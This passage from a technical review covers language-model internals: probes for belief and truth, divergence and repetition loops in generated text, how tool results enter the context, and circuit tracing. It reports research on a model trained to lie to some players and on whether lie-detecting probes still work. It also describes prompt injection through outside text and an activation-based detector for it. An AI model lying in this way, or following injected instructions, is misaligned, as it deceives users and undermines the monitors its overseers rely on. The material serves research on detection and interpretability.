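Differences in what the contexts contained may explain why Lampinen and colleagues saw much larger changes. A prompt to play Darwin gives the model a character but no arguments for each claim, whereas the chakra conversation contains many claims about the topic being tested. Stories also contain such claims, but the model doesn't assert them as its own. Perhaps a flip requires both a role and a series of relevant claims. The two papers also used different models and probes, so testing this would require varying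 role and claims separately in one model.

Calling these changes "belief" doesn't settle the question either. In Bigelow and colleagues' main experiments, the concept the model comes to "believe" is itself a persona, so their theory is compatible with role-playing. A model may also have no single internal quantity that corresponds to belief. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work in which the direction that predicts a model's accuracy was nearly at right angles to the direction behind its stated confidence.

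The probe itself may be at fault. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which a model should tell allies a secret bit (0 or 1) and tell rivals the opposite. A probe trained on conversations with allies could learn either the truth or the required answer, because the two differ only with rivals.

Training with rewards produced a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied to every rival. Jayabahu tested probes on this model's hidden states by measuring how often they ranked a random case with bit 1 above a random case with bit 0, where guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained only on allies scored 0.006 on rivals, an almost perfect reversal. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so they still contained information about the true bit. However, the prompt stated the bit outright, and the second probe may have detected a copy of it.

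Opposite-day training resolves the same kind of ambiguity, but only between truth and the expected answer. None of the training contexts contains arguments for a false answer to the question being tested. The direction could therefore measure whether an answer agrees with both general knowledge and the claims in the context. This would match truth for general facts, but not after a long conversation about chakras. One could test this by training a new probe on topical questions asked before and after several misleading conversations, then trying it on another misleading conversation. If the new probe still identified the true answers, the original probe had been measuring the wrong thing.

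Even that result would not prove that the model uses the information. In Jayabahu's game, when the successful probe's direction was added to the hidden states, the model answered rivals truthfully at most 2 times in 1,000.

### Using probes and features across a conversation

Testing a probe on general facts can give false reassurance, because the representations of those facts stayed in place while the representations of facts about the conversation's topic flipped. A lie detector could pass such a test at every turn and still classify false claims about chakras as true. Developers would need to test it on questions about that topic, asked late in the conversation.

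Retraining the probe for every context creates another problem, because a retrained probe can do worse than a fixed one. Jayabahu tried 14 system prompts on Llama 3.1 8B with the same weights. Probes retrained for each prompt scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals, while a single fixed probe never fell below 0.875. On one prompt, both probes were perfect on allies, but the retrained probe scored 0.080 on rivals and the fixed probe scored 0.986. But when the model had to infer the bit instead of reading it, a probe carried over from the original game scored as low as 0.282, while a retrained one reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both kinds of probe.

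Sparse autoencoders may have similar problems. These networks express each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary, and researchers label each feature by the texts that activate it. Labels based on short texts could be wrong late in a conversation, but Lampinen and colleagues did not test autoencoder features. One could check a label by measuring whether the feature still responds to the same statements after a long conversation about them.

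## How do sampling and tiny perturbations change a generated text?

A model's own output becomes part of its context, so one different token can change everything that follows. If the input changes slightly, the new text usually matches the original for a while, then differs in one token and soon has little in common with it. There is little evidence that small differences grow steadily from token to token, though some researchers call this divergence chaos. The opposite problem, in which a model keeps repeating the same passage, is better understood. Each repetition makes the next one more likely, and a low temperature makes the repetition harder to stop.

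### A choice with a threshold

The last token's final hidden state determines the scores for the next token, and greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score. If the top two tokens score 5.00 and 4.99, a perturbation that raises the second score by 0.02 changes which token is picked, but one that raises it by 0.005 does not. Even when the text stays the same, a small difference can remain in the stored keys and values that later tokens use.

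With random sampling, a small change in scores alters the probability of choosing each token, even if the highest-scoring token stays the same. Suppose two runs sample at temperature 1 with the same random numbers, and only two tokens are possible. If the tokens' scores are nearly tied, raising the lower score by 0.02 in one run shifts 0.5 percent of the probability to that token, so the runs choose differently 0.5 percent of the time. If the scores are 1 apart, the same change makes the sampled runs differ 0.4 percent of the time but has no effect on greedy decoding. Sampling is therefore slightly sensitive wherever the model is uncertain, while greedy decoding is sensitive only at near-ties.

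### Identical texts that suddenly separate

Jaca and colleagues tested how tiny perturbations change the text that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B generates with greedy decoding. They added random changes with a total length of about 0.0003 to the prompt's embeddings and compared the resulting texts. About 90 percent of the pairs began identically and then diverged abruptly. The distance between the hidden states sometimes shrank before the first different token. After that token, it jumped and soon levelled off.

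The separation looked smoother when another model turned each sentence into a vector and those vectors were compared. This is unsurprising, because each vector combines information from many tokens.

They also restricted attention to a window of recent tokens and counted how many tokens the model generated before the texts differed. With a window of one token, the texts never differed. With very small windows they differed almost at once, with intermediate windows they never did, and with large windows they differed after a delay.

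According to Jaca and colleagues, the intermediate range is stable because the perturbed prompt leaves the window before it has changed a token. The prompt can affect the text for longer than the window's length suggests, because information also travels indirectly. With a window of $w$ tokens, each layer can reach another $w-1$ tokens back, so a window of 100 tokens reaches back up to 2,772 positions across 28 layers. Once the text within that reach is identical in both runs, they must continue identically.

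The experiment confirms that attention carries the perturbation forward. This had to be true while the texts were the same, because a hidden difference can move between tokens only through attention. The experiment does not show that the difference grows as it moves.

### Rounding errors can change the text too

Users see similar divergence without adding any perturbation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. The main cause, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), is that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with server load. A different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. Running a model with a key-value cache instead of without one has a similar effect. Thinking Machines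 wrote versions of these operations that give the same result for any batch size, and Qwen3-8B then ran deterministically.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With the 16-bit format bfloat16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9 percent, which is fewer than three of the competition's 30 problems. With 32-bit numbers, the variation was close to zero.

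A generated text can change without changing the answer. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, had Qwen2.5-7B solve 256 school mathematics problems with greedy decoding, in batches of 16 and again in batches of 8. Only 2.3 percent of the answers changed. In three reasoning models that used random sampling, 10 to 22 percent changed, but none of these changes were among the 477 cases where the model finished within its token limit in both runs. Those cases were probably easier, so the result may not hold for hard problems that a model finishes only with a higher limit.

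### Is this chaos?

A chaotic system, in the textbook sense, stays within bounds, never repeats itself, and has nearby paths that move apart exponentially. Jaca and colleagues fitted exponential curves to the distances between their runs, but the fits were generally poor because the distances jumped. They therefore recommend counting the tokens until the texts first differ.

That waiting time could distinguish exponential growth from a simple threshold. Suppose a perturbation shifts the scores by the same small amount at every token. The text changes at the first near-tie close enough for that shift to reverse. If this happens after 200 tokens on average, a perturbation ten times smaller would take about 2,000 tokens, because such close ties are ten times rarer. If the difference instead grows by 5 percent per token, the smaller perturbation needs only about 47 extra tokens, the time it takes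 to grow tenfold. Jaca and colleagues do not report how the waiting time depends on the perturbation's size. The distances they measured shrink before the first different token, which is evidence against steady growth.

They also estimate a correlation dimension, which describes how quickly close pairs of points become rarer as the distance shrinks. In a set of dimension $D$, pairs within a tenth of a given distance are $10^D$ times rarer than pairs within the full distance. A path of 3,000 tokens, about the length of their context window, is too short to give a reliable estimate of a high dimension. It has roughly 4.5 million pairs, so if $D$ were above about 6.7, fewer than one pair would lie within the smaller distance, even if all the pairs lay within the larger one.

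States in the last layer showed a different pattern from random vectors, so the length of the path does not fully explain the measured dimension. But repetition could also lower the dimension, because a path that keeps returning to the same points has many pairs of points close together. The pattern broke down when Jaca and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6, which would also have reduced repetition. They treat the dimension as a sign of structure rather than a precise measurement.

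A more basic objection is that greedy decoding, strictly speaking, cannot be chaotic in the long run if the software drops the oldest tokens once the context is full. Pakniyat proves that such a system must eventually repeat. There are only finitely many possible contexts, so one must recur. The same context always leads to the same next token, so everything after it recurs too.

However, the theorem has little bearing on texts of practical length. Given its vocabulary and 1,024-token context window, GPT-2 small has about $10^{4814}$ possible contexts. If a fixed rule, picked at random, determined each next context, the first repeat would typically come after about $10^{2407}$ tokens. Pakniyat presents the theorem as an explanation of the repetition loops that people observe, but those often begin within a few hundred tokens, so they must have another cause.

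Computer simulations of the weather also have finitely many states, and researchers still usefully call them chaotic over limited times. Jaca and colleagues defend their use of "chaotic" in a similar way. They measure finite-time growth, treat the results as comparative diagnostics, and concede that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the long-run Lyapunov exponent. This is a reasonable answer to the theorem, but evidence of steady growth is still missing. Farid lists the Lyapunov exponent of ordinary text generation as unmeasured.

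### Feeding back an average instead of a token

Chaos is easier to establish if the model never has to choose a token. Jones studied a loop in which a fixed prompt is followed by a single vector $x$. The model computes a probability $p_t$ for every token $t$, and the average of the token embeddings $e_t$, weighted by these probabilities, replaces $x$:

$$F(x)=\sum_t p_t(x)\,e_t$$

Because $F$ is smooth, it has a Jacobian. In models that use the same embeddings for input and output, this is

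$$J_F=\frac{1}{T}\,\Sigma_p\,J_{\text{net}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, $J_{\text{net}}$ is the Jacobian of the network up to its final normalised hidden state, and $\Sigma_p$ is the covariance of the embeddings under the model's probabilities. With only two tokens, of probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the factor $\Sigma_p/T$ is proportional to $p(1-p)/T$. In an exact tie, this is 0.25 at temperature 1 and 0.5 at temperature 0.5. If one token scores 3 above the other, it is 0.045 at temperature 1 and only 0.005 at temperature 0.5. Lower temperatures thus make the loop more sensitive at ties and less sensitive where one token clearly leads, so it behaves more like greedy decoding.

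Jones found both repeating and chaotic behaviour in models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, where chaos means a positive Lyapunov exponent and no detected repetition over a few hundred steps. Changing the temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of 14 models, and in four detailed sweeps it occurred at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9. In some cases the chaos was temporary. In one region of temperatures and steering strengths for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 143 of 192 sampled cases had not settled into a repeating loop after 100,000 steps.

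The transitions also resemble those of textbook chaotic systems. As the steering or temperature changes, a loop can repeatedly double in length. The intervals between doublings shrink by a ratio that came within 0.008 percent of Feigenbaum's constant (about 4.669), which is the same for a wide class of simple systems.

Rounding errors changed the text mainly when the loop was chaotic. Jones reran the loops in 64-bit arithmetic and changed only how the computer grouped them into batches. The most probable tokens eventually differed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. The chaotic runs separated at about the time their Lyapunov exponents predicted. With bfloat16, even the repeating loops separated within one or two steps.

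This is much stronger evidence for chaos than the abrupt jumps in ordinary text, but it concerns a different system, because ordinary generation feeds back one definite token and lets the context grow. Jones also tested whether chaos in the continuous loop predicts errors in ordinary sampled answers. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts whose loop was chaotic, but the difference disappeared after accounting for the problems' difficulty.

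### Repetition loops as traps

Suppose a model is repeating a passage and the next token of the passage scores 3 above its only competitor. The probability of leaving at that token is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{3/T}}$$

which is 4.7 percent at temperature 1 and 0.25 percent at temperature 0.5. If all 20 tokens of a passage had this gap, the model would complete the next repetition 38 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 95 percent of the time at temperature 0.5.

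As long as the model stays in a loop, its context is fully determined, so one run gives the exact scores for every step. The probability of completing a repetition is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Farid shows that at low temperature, the probability of leaving during one repetition is approximately

$$r(T)\approx m\,e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest score gap in the loop and $m$ is the number of alternatives with that gap. The rate of a chemical reaction depends on temperature in the same way, with an energy barrier in place of $\Delta$.

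Farid tested this on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M with 40 prompts and 320 tokens of greedy decoding. In both models, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop, with a median loop length of 22 or 23 tokens. Farid also estimated the gap from how the escape probability changed with temperature, and the estimates were within about 6 or 7 percent of the measured gap. This agreement follows from the softmax formula, so it mainly confirms that the low-temperature approximation is accurate.

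The gap grows as the models repeat the text. In GPT-2, the median smallest gap rose from 0.36 in the second repetition to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At temperature 0.5, an increase from 0.36 to 2.33 makes escape through the closest alternative about 30 times less likely. Each completed repetition gives the model another example of the same continuation.

If the gap kept growing in proportion to the number of repetitions, a loop could last forever at any temperature. In most of Farid's loops, the gap instead seemed to approach a limit $\Delta_\infty$, though this was the best-fitting description for only 21 of 36 loops in GPT-2. With such a limit, the model eventually leaves every loop, but the wait can be very long. The temperature at which half of all runs would still be in the loop after $N$ repetitions is approximately

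$$T_{1/2}\approx\frac{\Delta_\infty}{\ln(mN/\ln 2)}$$

With a limit of 4 and one alternative, this temperature is 1.5 for 10 repetitions and 0.55 for 1,000. Real loops have more alternatives and start with smaller gaps, so the measured temperatures are lower. In GPT-2, the median temperature fell from 0.67 for one repetition to 0.40 for 1,024.

In the Pythia family, larger models needed higher temperatures to escape. The table gives medians, with the temperature for 16 repetitions.

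| Model | Limit of the smallest gap | Temperature at which half remain |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.6 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.5 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.8 | 0.64 |

### When the sampler removes the exit

The usual sampling settings can make a loop inescapable. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a total probability such as 90 percent. In the example with a gap of 3, the loop's token has a probability of 95.3 percent at temperature 1, so top-p keeps that token and removes the only other candidate.

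Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, prove that top-p sampling with a threshold above one half locks a token if and only if the token's probability reaches the threshold. Plain temperature sampling never locks a token, because every token keeps some probability. They tested eleven models on passages repeated up to 200 times. With a top-p threshold of 0.9, 71 to 100 percent of the passages were completely locked during the last ten repetitions.

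The effect of temperature depends on whether the software applies it before or after top-p. Some software applies temperature first, so lowering it to 0.7 can make top-p keep only one token, even if that token's original probability was only 0.823. Other software applies top-p first. If the text is in a loop where top-p keeps only one token at each step, raising the temperature cannot break the loop because top-p has already removed the alternatives.

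Many samplers also subtract a penalty from the scores of tokens already in the text. A fixed penalty of 3 raises the probability at which locking is certain from 0.9 to 0.9945, but a strongly reinforced loop can still exceed that. Under top-p, the text is guaranteed to escape the loop if the penalty keeps growing with each repetition and unused tokens keep some minimum probability.

DRY, a repetition penalty common in software for running models locally, grows exponentially with the length of the repeated passage. To protect formatting, it restarts its count of that length after line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, which limits the penalty in structured text such as lists. DRY left 61 percent of locked passages locked when their longest stretch without such a character was 6 tokens, but only 0.2 percent when it was 8 tokens.

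Chen and Wang therefore added a penalty that grows with the number of repetitions. In 1,800 structured texts from five models, the number of loops fell from 167 to 34, and none of them ran to the length limit. DRY's original length penalty reduced accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Replacing it with the new penalty avoided this loss, and only one of the 1,800 texts looped to the limit.

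### The temperature range for coherent text

Raising the temperature ends most loops but eventually makes the text incoherent. Farid generated 120 texts of 200 tokens at each temperature from GPT-2 and from Pythia-160M. A text counted as repetitive if it repeated more four-token sequences than 95 percent of human texts did. It counted as incoherent if it was less predictable to another language model than 90 percent of human texts were.

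At temperature 0.3, 68 percent of GPT-2's texts and 74 percent of Pythia's ended in a loop. At 0.7, at most 6 percent did. The share of texts that were neither repetitive nor incoherent peaked at temperature 0.8, with 82 percent for GPT-2 and 71 percent for Pythia. At 0.6 and 0.9, it was below 25 percent in both models. The temperature range that produced such texts was wider in larger Pythia models, but its exact width depends on the cut-offs chosen for repetition and predictability, which don't measure meaning.

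Farid also gave 18 school mathematics problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model whose developers recommend a temperature of 0.6. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, it reached the answer 5 times at temperature 0.2, 10 times at 0.4, 11 times at 0.6 and 4 times at 1.0. The drop from 0.6 to 1.0 is narrowly statistically significant ($p=0.04$), but the difference between 0.2 and 0.6 is not significant ($p=0.09$). At 0.2, the model kept rephrasing the same step until it ran out of tokens on 13 of the 18 problems. A test for exact repetition would have missed this, because no text repeated itself exactly.

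Adjusting the temperature during generation did not improve on a well-chosen fixed temperature. Farid tried three methods on GPT-2:

- Raising the temperature whenever a loop appeared cut the share of looping texts at a starting temperature of 0.3 from 68 to 6 percent, but 94 percent of the texts were still repetitive.
- Deleting the text back to the start of the loop and sampling again removed every exact loop at temperature 0.5, but 91 percent of the texts were still repetitive.
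- Continuously adjusting the temperature according to how repetitive and predictable the text was gave 21 to 83 percent coherent texts, compared with 82 percent for the best fixed temperature.

Farid argues that these methods change the randomness of the next choice, while the repeated text remains in the context and keeps making further repetition more likely. This explanation fits the first method best, since the second deletes the loop, although similar phrases may remain earlier in the text. Farid suggests editing the stored keys and values or steering the hidden states instead. Chen and Wang's penalty leaves the repeated text in place but counteracts its effect on the scores. It has not been compared with Farid's methods on the same texts.

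## What happens when a tool's output enters the context?

A tool can add thousands of tokens to the context at once, without the model sampling them one by one from its own probabilities. The hidden states of earlier tokens don't change, so the result can affect only later tokens, which attend to it. Researchers have rarely measured how those later states change. The closest experiments, with retrieved documents and simulated tools, suggest that the result's content matters, but none fully separates the effect of content from the effects of length, position and source label.

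### From the call to the next token

Suppose a user asks an agent whether an order has shipped. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function and gives the order number. The software that runs the model detects the end of the call and stops generation. It then runs the function and converts the answer into text. *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026) writes this as

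$$F(\alpha)=R^{-1}\big(A(R(\alpha))\big)$$

where $R$ converts the text $\alpha$ of the call into program values, $A$ is the outside function, and $R^{-1}$ converts the answer back into text. The software appends this text to the context, usually between markers that label it as a tool result.

The result's tokens then pass through the same layers, with the same weights, as any other tokens. The model can process them together in one run because they are all known in advance, whereas generating the same number of tokens would take one run for each. Every result token can attend to the question and the call, and later tokens can attend to the result.

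A few systems also return vectors. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), a learned projection converts a chess engine's internal representation of the position into extra "state tokens" in the language model's context, which don't correspond to any words.

When a model looks up an order, the tool result depends on a database outside the model. Sampled text depends only on the context and the sampler's random numbers, so it can't contain new information about the order. A tool result can also be text that the model would be very unlikely to sample. If the database returns a seven-digit tracking number that nothing in the context hints at, the model would have guessed it about once in ten million tries, and top-p sampling might have excluded some of its digits altogether.

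As with a replayed conversation, the hidden states depend on the tokens and the markers around them, not on who wrote them.

### Two modes and a jump

Pakniyat describes this process as a hybrid system, which combines step-by-step motion with sudden jumps. The system has a generation mode, in which the context grows by one sampled token per step, and a tool mode, in which generation pauses. It switches to the tool mode when the context reaches a "switching manifold", here the set of contexts that end in a completed call. When the tool returns an observation $y$, the context $s$ jumps to

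$$s^+=\Pi_T\big(\Phi(s,\mathrm{enc}(y))\big)$$

where $\mathrm{enc}$ turns the observation into tokens, $\Phi$ adds them to the context, and $\Pi_T$ keeps only the last $T$ tokens.

The truncation $\Pi_T$ matters when results are long. If the limit is 1,024 tokens and a 300-token result is added to a 900-token context, $\Pi_T$ drops the oldest 176 tokens, perhaps including the user's request. Dropping them can also change the hidden states of the remaining tokens.

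The theorem that greedy decoding must eventually repeat still holds if a tool always gives the same answer to the same call, but it can fail if the tool reads a clock or a changing database.

The hybrid description helps distinguish the steps, but so far it is mostly notation. Pakniyat leaves a detailed mathematical treatment of the switching to future work.

### Bounds on errors over successive claims

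Pakniyat proves two results about errors in a series of claims that an evaluator can compare with reference values, such as the intermediate results of a calculation. Let $e_j$ be the error of claim $j$, with zero meaning correct.

The first result assumes that as long as every claim so far is correct, the next one is wrong with probability at least $\alpha$, whatever the text. Multiplying the chances of success gives

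$$P(\text{first } M \text{ claims all correct})\le(1-\alpha)^M$$

The second assumes that, given any text so far, the expected error of the next claim exceeds the current error by at least $\delta\ge 0$. Adding up the increases over $m$ further claims gives

$$\mathbb E[e_{j+m}\mid\text{text so far}]\ge e_j+m\delta$$

If $\alpha=0.05$, an agent has at most a 36 percent chance of making 20 correct claims in a row. If the current error is 2 and $\delta=0.1$, the expected error after ten more claims is at least 3.

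Suppose a reliable calculator guarantees 10 of the 20 claims. The chance of a mistake on those claims is zero, so the first assumption fails for any positive $\alpha$. Applying the 5 percent only to the other 10 claims raises the bound from 36 to 60 percent. A tool can also break the second assumption, because the expected error falls when a result corrects an error of 2. An unreliable tool could instead make later mistakes more likely.

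These bounds depend almost entirely on their assumptions. Pakniyat does not measure $\alpha$ or $\delta$ for any model, and explicitly leaves open how outside information changes the errors. The second assumption cannot hold for long if errors have a maximum. With errors between 0 and 1 and $\delta=0.1$, it must fail within about ten claims. We cannot infer anything about the final answer from the first bound, because a later claim can correct an earlier one.

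### Feeding a model's output back to it

*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) reports measurements of loops that resemble an agent's. Tacheny had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model transform a sentence about music 50 times, using each output as the next input. A separate model turned every sentence into an embedding, and Tacheny compared the embeddings with a similarity score calibrated to human judgements.

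| Instruction at every step | Similarity to the previous sentence | Similarity to the first sentence | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite more fluently, keeping the meaning | 0.82–0.95 | about 0.75 | 1 to 5 |
| Summarise, then negate the main idea | mostly 0.2–0.6 | mostly below 0.2 | none |

Tacheny calls the first loop contractive and the second exploratory, and concludes that the prompt determines which behaviour occurs. The prompts clearly made a difference, but an instruction to keep the meaning should produce similar sentences whatever the loop's dynamics. A contraction in the mathematical sense brings different starting points together, so a test with one starting sentence can't show it. The rewriting loop also did not reach a fixed point, where the similarity between successive sentences would be 1. At the middle setting of the clustering algorithm, its sentences formed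 two clusters, but only after the algorithm had set aside 15 of the 49 as outliers.

The loops had no tools, and each prompt contained only the latest sentence, so the context did not accumulate. Sentence embeddings also can't show what happened to the hidden states of the model that wrote the sentences.

In a preliminary test for *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) read the hidden states of Qwen2.5 models. The model receives a stream of symbols, presented as tool inputs and outputs, and chooses some of them. Each symbol updates the state of a simple machine, which might, for instance, track the remainder of a binary number after division by 5. The prompt doesn't explain the machine's rule. Allchin trained a linear probe to identify the machine's state from the residual stream at the token where the model acts.

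After 8 steps, the probe identified the remainder with a balanced accuracy of 0.61 in the 3-billion-parameter model, where chance is 0.20. After 24 steps, its accuracy was only 0.09 above chance in that model and 0.14 above chance in the 7-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning models to predict the state did not prevent the decline. Models with 14 billion parameters did no better on the remainder tasks than those with 1.5 billion.

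The model may track the state less accurately as updates accumulate, but the decline could also come from the text getting longer with every step. Since the untrained model was never taught to calculate remainders, the probe may partly be reconstructing them from the recent symbols. The probe may also recover a state that the model doesn't use to choose its actions. In one model trained by reinforcement learning on remainders after division by 7, the probe's accuracy was 0.78, but the model earned less reward than random play. Allchin did not compare hidden states before and after a tool result.

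### What changes after a result?

Much of the work on tool use probes the model before it calls a tool. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a linear probe on the last prompt token ranked a task that needed a tool above one that didn't 89 to 96 percent of the time. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), deleting a tool from the list in the prompt shifted that token's hidden state toward the tool the model would use instead.

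Studies of whole episodes are beginning to appear, and *REVEAL* (2026) cites several that use agents' internal states to predict failure or steer later actions. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), an agent in a simulated environment formed a strong but wrong belief after acting and barely revised it when the environment's feedback arrived. A result can therefore be in the context and still have little effect on the next decision.

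Sun and Kazakov (2026) ran the nearest test with tool results, in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*. Their agent, Qwen3-32B, handled simulated customer requests for a shop. They trained a probe to predict, from the hidden states at two tool calls, whether the first call's result supplied an argument for the second. The probe ranked a dependent pair above an independent one 87 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for a probe given only the order and number of calls.

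They then altered a single tool result and let the agent continue. Swapping an identifier for another valid one barely changed how well the decoded dependencies matched the correct ones. Emptying the result noticeably changed the decoded dependencies, but left their average match with the correct ones unchanged. The contrast between the two edits is therefore weaker than it first appears, because their effects were measured differently. Only 32 of the 120 swaps affected a field that a later call would have used.

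A second test is more informative because it replayed 185 recorded episodes with the later calls held fixed. Any change in later hidden states therefore had to come from the altered result and not from a new plan. Swapping a value shifted the decoded dependencies by 0.02 standard deviations, and emptying the result shifted them by 0.70. The probe evidently responds more to whether a result contains usable information than to the particular value. But an empty result is also shorter, which moves every later token to an earlier position and may explain some of the larger shift. The probe detects only dependencies, so the hidden states may still have encoded the swapped value.

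### Evidence from retrieved documents

Retrieved documents enter the context much as tool results do. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, gave three models questions either alone or with a document that was relevant, misleading but on a similar subject, or random, and compared the hidden states at the last prompt token. Random documents moved the final-layer states furthest from the states produced without a document, while relevant documents moved them surprisingly little.

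Much of the large shift in hidden states probably reflects the model declining to answer. On trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B could answer unaided, a random document made it decline 98 percent of the time. The base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, declined 4 percent of the time, and its hidden states hardly shifted.

Yeh and Li conclude that relevant documents often fail to influence the hidden states enough when the model doesn't know the answer. This is hard to reconcile with their accuracy figures. Gemma answered 65 percent of such trivia questions correctly with a relevant document, and by definition it had failed all of them without one. Evidently, a small overall shift in the hidden states can be enough for the model to answer correctly.

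In prompt injection, outside text contains instructions that the user did not give. To detect it, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (*Get my drift?*, 2024) recorded the last token's activations for the user's task alone, then for the task followed by a passage, and subtracted one from the other. In six models, a linear classifier used this difference to separate passages with an inserted instruction from clean ones almost perfectly.

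The experiments varied where the instruction appeared in the passage and included longer documents, so length probably doesn't explain the difference. A question phrased as a direct instruction also triggered the detector more than the same question occurring naturally in a passage, so the difference depended on how the model was likely to read the text. However, the prompts asked the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, which probably made instructions stand out. An appendix suggests that detection may work without this step.

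### Separating content, length, position and label

The effect of the source label has to be tested separately from the effect of the text itself. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed identical text in an assistant, user or system message. In 13 of 25 models, the hidden states separated the assistant version from the other two. In Qwen3.8-27B, this separation appeared at all 64 layers and was as large near the end of the message as near its start. The main experiment did not include tool messages, but the method would extend to them easily.

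In a suitable experiment, a researcher would pause recorded agent episodes just after a tool call and continue each one with different results. The researcher would then add the same text to every version, such as a question about the order, and compare the hidden states at those final tokens. The stored keys and values before the result are identical, so any difference must come from the tool result.

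| Factor | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Content | "Tuesday" to "Thursday" in the shipping date | number of tokens, positions, label |
| Length | add neutral filler after the result | result, label, position numbers of the final tokens |
| Position | skip position numbers before the final tokens | all text and labels |
| Source label | put the result in a user message instead | result and position numbers |

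In the length comparison, the version without filler would skip the filler's position numbers so that the final tokens have the same positions in both versions. Testing changes in combination would show whether, for instance, a changed date matters less in a long result.

The fixed continuation isolates the effect on hidden states but prevents the agent from reacting. A second run should therefore let the agent generate freely and record its next action. Li and colleagues' editing method could then test whether the label itself influences that action. They changed eight directions per layer to give models' own messages the internal coordinates of user messages, and the models almost stopped claiming those messages as their own. Applying this edit to a tool result that contains an instruction would show whether the model follows the instruction more often when its hidden states mark the result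 as coming from the user.

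## Can circuits explain what spectra and shapes describe?

Researchers have used circuit analysis to explain the massive activations that a feed-forward block can write into hidden states, and the curve along which Claude 3.5 Haiku represents its position on a line of text. The bottleneck in Llama's Jacobians still has no comparable explanation. The usual method for tracing circuits holds attention weights fixed, so it cannot explain why a token attends where it does.

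### How an induction head copies a token

If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to continue with B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two attention heads in different layers that does this. The circuit's steps are easiest to follow without normalisation and feed-forward blocks.

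The earlier head attends from each token to the one before it. At B, it reads A's embedding $e_A$ and adds a vector $m_A$ to the residual stream:

$$h_B = e_B + m_A$$

The vector $m_A$ marks B as preceded by A. It points in a different direction from the embeddings, so a later head can distinguish "comes after A" from "is A".

At the second A, the induction head computes a query from $e_A$. Its key matrix responds to marks and not to embeddings, so B gets a high score and the first A does not:

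$$s=\frac{(e_A W_Q)\cdot(m_A W_K)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The head then copies B. If B receives the attention weight $a$, and $c_B$ is B's value vector after the head's output matrix, the state at the second A becomes

$$h_A = e_A + a\,c_B$$

The vector $c_B$ points in a direction that raises B's output score. Suppose B's attention score is 8 higher than that of each of 999 other tokens, and $c_B$ at full weight would raise B's output score by 5. Then $a$ is 0.75 and B's output score rises by 3.7. If B's probability was 1 percent before this step, it is now about 30 percent.

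A plot of the second A's depth path would show a step along $c_B$ at this layer, but not that the step came from B or that it depended on a mark written in an earlier layer.

The circuit can copy almost any B after almost any A, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing whether attention heads continue repeated sequences of random tokens. They followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing heads from small models showed that induction heads cause part of this improvement. The evidence that they cause most of it in large models is mainly correlational.

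### What attribution graphs freeze

Tracing every vector by hand is impractical in a large model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) automate much of this work in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that reproduces the outputs of the feed-forward blocks from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For a given prompt, they then freeze the attention weights and the lengths that normalisation divides by.

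With these held fixed, every path from one feature to the next is linear. The input to feature $t$, before its activation function, is therefore a sum:

$$z_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined strength of all the linear paths from $s$ to $t$. An attribution graph draws each term as an edge. If one feature contributes $3\times0.5=1.5$ and another contributes $2\times(-0.25)=-0.5$, the total input is 1, and the graph shows that the first feature did most to activate $t$. Token embeddings and error nodes are also sources. Error nodes contain whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

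With the error nodes included, the graph matches the original model's output exactly on its own prompt, but this does not prove that the model computes the output the way the graph does. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the transcoder without error nodes in an 18-layer model, it chose the same top token as the original model on only about half of the test prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues also changed features in both the frozen model and the real one. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they differed more over further layers, especially in magnitude. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation causes the errors in magnitude. This is plausible, since normalisation in the real model would rescale a state lengthened by a perturbation.

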